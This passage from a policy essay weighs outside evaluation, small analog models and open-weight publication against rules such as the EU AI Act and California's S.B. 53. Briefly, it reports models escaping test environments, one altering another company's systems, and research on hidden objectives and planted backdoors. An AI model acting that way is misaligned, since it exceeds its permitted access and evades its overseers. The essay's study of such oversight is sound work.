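Supporters of outside evaluation can reply that evaluators need a company's permission only because the present arrangements are voluntary, and that a law could remove that requirement. Banks cannot turn away their supervisors, and the meatpackers of 1906 could not shut out inspectors. A statute could let a public body choose the evaluators and set how they are paid, forbid companies to end their access, and give a legislature or court the right to see redacted evidence. Gold is right that the companies would lobby over the details, but a right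 of entry is simpler to write than a long list of technical standards, and harder to weaken unnoticed. Its main limit is territorial, because an American law could put evaluators inside Anthropic but not inside DeepSeek.

### Which examinations need the weights

Examiners can run many tests, including jailbreaks and benchmarks, through an interface, especially if the developer switches off its filters for them. The four companies in METR's pilot also supplied raw chains of thought, the text a model produces before its final answer. Ordinary customers may not see this text.

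Recording a model's activations or fine-tuning it requires the weights, but the examiner doesn't need a copy of them. The developer can run the examiner's program on its own computers and hand over the results, provided the examiner can confirm that the developer ran the right model. The best evidence that this extra access matters is still the experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which the team limited to prompts missed the model's hidden objective.

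Answering questions about what the developer knew or did requires documents, training records and interviews. METR used this kind of access to make its discoveries about the two risk reports. It could not have found a missing survey answer by studying even a perfect copy of Claude. An evaluator inside the company can in principle learn more than someone who has downloaded the weights, but fewer people can check the evaluator's work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

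### Small models built like the large one

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to publish a small "analog" of each frontier model, so that anyone could study how a model works inside while the full version stays closed. The developer would have to release the analog's weights within three months of launching the frontier model. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many parameters, and the developer would train it on the same data, then distil it from the large model. Anyone could use it under a permissive licence. If a company failed to publish one, regulators could fine it or suspend its future releases.

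The researchers, who work at the AI company Martian, estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the large model's training budget. But an analog that size would often be too small. Under their own rule, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need an analog with 14 to 140 billion parameters. An analog at the upper end of that range might also be useful to criminals.

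The proposal depends on whether findings from a small model carry over to the large one. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers found a pattern of activations that suppressed a planted backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters. They adapted it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100% to under 5%. Another team transferred similar adjustments from a one-billion-parameter model to one with eight billion. These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, and the proposal would require transfer to models 20 to 200 times larger.

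Adapting an adjustment this way also requires access to the large model, so outsiders could develop a repair on the analog but only the developer could apply it. The analog may lack a dangerous ability that the large model has, because the analog is smaller. Analogs would be better suited to studying how a family of models works than to deciding whether one of them is safe to release.

The table compares these arrangements as they work now, or as their authors propose them, with publication of the full weights.

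| Arrangement | Independence from the developer | Depth | Power to act on a bad result | Added misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety report | None | Staff can see everything; the public sees a selection | The developer can delay or withdraw the model | Low, if it omits dangerous details |
| Fact label | None, unless somebody checks it | Basic facts and perhaps benchmark scores | Customers can choose another model | Negligible |
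| Government institute | High, but open to political pressure | The model before release, and more if the developer cooperates | None under the voluntary scheme; could block or withdraw under Amodei's June proposal | Low |
| Evaluators inside the company | Limited while the company can end their access | Greatest: models, internal data and staff | Publicity | Low, but more people hold secrets |
| Small analog model | High, because anyone can examine it | Full access to a much smaller relative | Outsiders can warn; only the developer can repair the large model | Moderate, rising with the analog's size |
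| Published weights | High, because anyone can examine them | Full access to the finished model, but not to data or internal records | Outsiders can warn or publish a modified version; nobody can recall copies | Highest for a dangerous model, and irreversible |

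## Which rules published weights can replace

To decide whether published weights make a proposed rule unnecessary, a legislator can work through five questions:

1. What harm should the rule prevent? "Unsafe AI" is too vague to test, whereas "a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers" is specific enough.
2. Who suffers the harm? Information may be enough to protect the person who chose the model, but a third party needs somebody with the power to act.
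3. Do the weights contain the missing information? They contain the model's abilities and faults, though these may be hard to find. They do not contain the developer's data, test results or plans.
4. Who will look, and who can act on what they find?
5. How much misuse does publication add?

Published weights make a rule that developers must disclose a model's number of parameters redundant, at least when publishing them doesn't lead to more misuse. The rule would protect buyers from paying for a smaller model than the seller promised, but anyone with the file can count the parameters, and a disappointed buyer can choose another model. Most of the laws and proposals in the table are harder to judge than this one.

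| Measure | Kind of rule | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Disclosure, with testing for the riskiest models | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Exempt from some duties if open-source and without systemic risk |
| California's S.B. 53 | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 | No general exemption |
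| White House review | Pre-release testing | Voluntary, announced in August 2026 | Reportedly left out |
| California's S.B. 1047 | Testing and blocking | Dead; the governor vetoed it in 2024 | Would have covered the most expensive models |
| US export rule on weights | Blocking exports | Abandoned from May 2025 | Exempt |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Liability | Proposal of October 2026 | Companies would publish some weights in return |
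| Research safe harbour | Liability | Academic proposal of 2025 | Would cover only restricted, non-commercial research releases |

### Disclosure

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known exemption for open models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation results, and show it to regulators on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers still need the copyright policy and the data summary, but they can skip the documentation for regulators and for other companies.

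A developer qualifies for the exemption only if it publishes the weights, licenses the model so that anyone may use, modify and share it, and publishes information about the model's architecture and use. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the developer may not make money from the model, for example by selling a second licence or demanding users' data in exchange for access. Meta's October release of Muse Spark Open, with its "limited commercial terms", would probably not qualify.

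*Recital 104*, part of the Act's preamble, explains why developers of open models must still provide a data summary and a copyright policy. An open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Whether a release already reveals the information is a sensible test, but the Act applies it unevenly. The exemption covers the document that would record the developer's evaluation results, even though published weights do not contain those results. The exemption is easier to defend as a way to spare small developers some paperwork than on the grounds that the public already has the information.

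The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the danger of serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must test it against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also notify the Commission while still developing the model.

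However, computing power is a crude measure of danger. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by Lindsey's figure, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone must first notice what the model can do.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern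 mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall of an open-weight model could at most remove the files from European hosts.

California's S.B. 53 requires companies to disclose information that weights cannot provide. Companies that train the largest models must publish a short report with each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Nobody could tell from the weights whether a company had followed its safety plan, or whether one of its engineers had argued against the release.

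Publishing a model's weights can replace narrower disclosure rules that require only facts about the finished model. Outsiders can determine its size, structure and scores on public tests themselves, often more reliably than by reading the developer's account. The person at risk is usually the buyer, and hosting companies and reviewers have commercial reasons to publish comparisons. A legislature could let developers choose between publishing the weights and reporting these facts.

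### Testing before release

Pre-release tests mostly protect third parties, such as patients whose records a hacker might steal. Outsiders can find a model's dangerous abilities after its weights are published, but by then criminals have the model too. Publication therefore cannot replace tests meant to inform the decision to publish.

The White House review covers closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones, although a developer can more easily correct a mistake about a closed model. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to this gap in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He argues that the industry campaign against banning open models "overshot its mark". He agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but does not think open models should therefore escape safety reviews.

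MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, an outside contractor's configuration error gave it access to the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason to excuse that version from the tests its closed predecessor needed just because Meta planned to publish it. Open models can have similar accidents. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's systems.

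Reviewers can test an open model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is one answer to opponents of such reviews, who often say that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. His answer is weaker because the developer of a closed model can monitor its fine-tuning service and cut off abusive customers.

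Marginal risk provides a better argument for exempting some open models. If a model only matches what criminals can already get, a long review delays a useful product and protects hardly anyone. But showing that a model is no more capable than existing ones requires a test. A short screening test for every large model, followed by a full review of those near the frontier, would put little burden on developers of weaker models.

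### Blocking a release

The power to block a release lets a regulator act on a bad test result. Published weights cannot replace this power, because weights are published only if no regulator has blocked their release. American governments have considered such powers several times but have not created a lasting one for open weights.

S.B. 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that cost more than $100 million to train if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that parts of the bill would "devastate the open-source community" (quoted in Atkinson 2025, *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in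 risky settings.

NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, issued the department's inconclusive finding on open weights in July 2024 and also described measures short of a ban. A law could require developers to widen access in stages while watching for harm, or an agency could review a model's licence before release. Supporters of restrictions told NTIA that limiting access to models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to design and produce.

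In January 2025 the department issued an export rule that required licences for some closed weights but not for published ones. The department reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". It began to abandon the rule that May, according to *The open weight paradox*. Both decisions came before any open-weight model could build a sophisticated exploit by itself, so a legislator can learn little from either about the models of late 2026.

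### Enforcing a ban

MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes. On this view, a ban would stop legitimate American companies but not criminals abroad, who could still download the model. MacCarthy answers that criminals need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them. An American ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and pushing a model onto the dark web would deter ordinary users.

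Which of them is right depends largely on the size of the model. Few criminals own enough hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so a ban on hosting it would hinder many of them. The same ban would hardly affect the use of a model that runs on a single graphics chip, because anyone with a saved copy could keep using it. Regulating hosts will become less effective as developers make smaller models more capable.

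Export controls have a similar limitation. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The June export control order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worked because every request went through one company.

Foreign developers and hosts remain the largest gap. MacCarthy wants the United States to cooperate with China against narrow, shared dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass safety reviews to enter the American market, and that exempting open models gives up this leverage.

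In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert asks whether blocking a release would merely shift access to another country. An American ban on a model already published in China would probably do that, but stopping an American company from publishing a uniquely dangerous model might prevent access, because nobody else would have a copy.

### Whether weights are speech

An American ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they publish. When Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle, the State Department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech, as Lawfare recounts.

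Courts may treat weights differently from source code, because programmers write code partly for other people to read and hardly anyone can read weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a bill that would restrict the release of weights if the developer could not certify that the model was reasonably safe. It argues that such a law regulates weights because of what they do, and that weights generally express nothing. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have "a clear claim" to count as pure speech. If courts agreed, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling reason and restrict no more than necessary.

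*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Courts have required other licensing systems to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. An agency that tested models could offer the same. The agency would probably need a new law first, because courts expect Congress to grant major powers in clear terms. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

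Disclosure rules face a milder version of this problem. Courts once gave legislatures considerable freedom to make businesses state plain facts. But in 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres disclose information about their services, and according to Lawfare, this and later developments can make disclosure laws harder to defend. Voluntary publication avoids this difficulty, but Gold's proposal would require publication, which could be unconstitutional for the same reason as a ban if weights are speech.

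### Liability and rules on use

Published weights can help a court decide a liability case. An expert can run the model that caused the harm even years later, whereas a closed developer might have retired its model by then. But the weights do not compensate the victim or show who ran the model or what instructions it received. If a bank has fine-tuned an open model, a rejected loan applicant would also need the bank's private version.

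The law also has to decide which of several parties should pay. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. They describe a partial answer in the EU, where a company that significantly changes a model's abilities, generality or systemic risk takes on a provider's duties. This rule works for a company that adapts a model openly, but not for an anonymous user who removes its safeguards.

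Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that duties should match what each party knows and controls. The main example is a 2025 California law on age checks, which required operating system providers to ask for users' ages during account setup. Apple and Microsoft can do this easily, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts. Legislators revised the bill to exempt anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely excludes non-commercial open-source software and gives lighter duties to certain organisations that support it.

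Lawmakers made these exceptions because open developers could not reasonably comply, not because openness had solved the problem. Such an exemption leaves the original harm in place, so legislators need to ask who else could prevent it. If an open-weight model helps hackers, for example, a company that hosts the model can monitor its customers even though the developer cannot.

### Safe harbours

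The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour that would protect the leading AI companies from antitrust liability if they published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the companies want this protection so that they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation. The safe harbour would not protect a developer whose model had harmed somebody.

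Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, so the proposal keeps pre-release testing and adds publication of the weights. The proposal's value to the public would depend on how old the published models could be, because a company might meet the schedule with models that Chinese developers had already overtaken.

Atkinson, a former lawyer for Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, opposes general exemptions for open-source AI. He argues that open developers often copy books and personal data as closed ones do, then distribute the results to everyone. A closed developer can later delete somebody's personal information from its dataset, but an open one cannot retrieve the copies that others have downloaded. Atkinson argues that difficulty does not excuse breaking the law, even if open developers say compliance is impossible.

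He would make an exception only for scientific research. The institution would have to be a non-profit whose main purpose was research, not product development. It could release its work only to verified researchers, for non-commercial use, under a licence requiring others to share their versions on the same terms. He would also require hosting sites to demand proper documentation and to remove material from uploaders who refused to fix problems.

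A model that met Atkinson's conditions would not be open-weight in the sense used here, because not everyone could download it. He admits that his approach could make open-source development "prohibitively expensive and complex". His argument is strongest on copyright and privacy, because publishing weights does nothing for the author or patient whose data the developer took. It is less relevant to whether a developer with lawful training data should have to file a report on the model's abilities.

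### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice between publication and a rule depends on. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that faults in a closed model cost the public *H* = 100 a year. If the developer publishes the weights, outside inspectors find a share *d* = 0.6 of the faults, weighted by the harm they cause. Users then repair or replace a share *r* = 0.5 of the copies. Inspection therefore prevents 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the harm. Publication also adds misuse that costs *M* = 5. The total yearly cost is:

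*H*(1 − *dr*) + *M* = 100(1 − 0.3) + 5 = 75

Alternatively, the government leaves the weights closed and adopts a rule that halves the harm but costs 20 to follow and enforce. The total is then 50 + 20 = 70, so the rule is slightly better. Changing the repair rate or the amount of misuse can reverse the result:

| Case | Share repaired, *r* | Added misuse, *M* | Cost with publication | Cost with the rule |
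|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 5 | 75 | 70 |
| Users repair more copies | 0.8 | 5 | 57 | 70 |
| The same, with a more dangerous model | 0.8 | 40 | 92 | 70 |

When added misuse costs 5, publication is cheaper only if *dr*, the share of faults found multiplied by the share of copies repaired, is greater than 0.35. If inspectors find 60% of the faults, users must repair more than about 58% of the copies. If users repair 80%, publication remains cheaper until added misuse costs 18. Even if inspectors found every fault, publication would not be cheaper if users repaired only a third of the copies. Supporters of open weights therefore have as much reason to work on getting repairs installed as on finding faults.

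A government could also do both. If the rule halves the harm that inspection leaves, the total in the starting case is 35 + 20 + 5 = 60, which is better than either measure alone. If the rule catches all the faults that inspection would have fixed, the total is 50 + 20 + 5 = 75, and inspection adds nothing. A rule is most useful alongside published weights when it reveals problems that outsiders cannot find, such as those in the training data.

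The example also leaves out the benefits of wider access, including cheaper products, research and freedom from a single supplier. In the starting case, publication would be better than the rule if these benefits were worth more than 5 a year. The example also leaves out the cost of inspectors and whether a badly designed rule would protect large companies from competition.

A yearly average can also hide very different dangers. An average misuse cost of 5 a year could mean steady petty fraud, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing 5,000. A government might reasonably pay more to avoid the disaster than the fraud, especially when it cannot withdraw the model afterwards. The total also doesn't show who pays. A rule that saves software buyers 30 and costs bystanders 25 produces a net gain of 5, even though the bystanders never agreed to bear that cost.

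### Tiered release

A developer can also give different groups different kinds of access, depending on how dangerous the model is. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose in *Beyond the Binary* that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get access to UK Biobank medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

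Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to help set common thresholds, because companies currently choose their own. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, an update to R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the scores do not prove that R1 was as dangerous, but the case still shows that one company's caution achieves little if another publishes a similar model.

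Tse and colleagues published a more detailed framework in November 2026. They estimate the danger from what a model can do after modification, who might misuse it and where people will run it, and weigh this against society's ability to withstand the harm. Since the developer of an open model can't monitor its users, a capability that would be acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous to publish. They assume that one skilled team may remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have done it themselves.

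The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, so the developer can publish the weights. A model in the yellow zone gets restricted or staged access, and one in the red zone stays unpublished until its developer has reassessed it. Tse and colleagues also recommend reviewing the thresholds periodically to catch risk that builds up over several releases.

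One cited example is Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. The early stages gave defenders some time to prepare, but Z.ai decided for itself when to publish the weights. A staged release protects the public only if a bad result at one stage can prevent the next, which probably requires an outside body with the power to stop the release.

Restricted access has drawbacks too. One approved researcher could leak the weights, leaving the developer with no more control than if it had published them. Researchers would also need permission, so they would lose some of the independence that makes published weights valuable. These drawbacks are hardest to justify for weaker models. For releases well below the frontier, Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and the open-source community, which leaves outside inspectors to do much of what a regulator might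 otherwise do.
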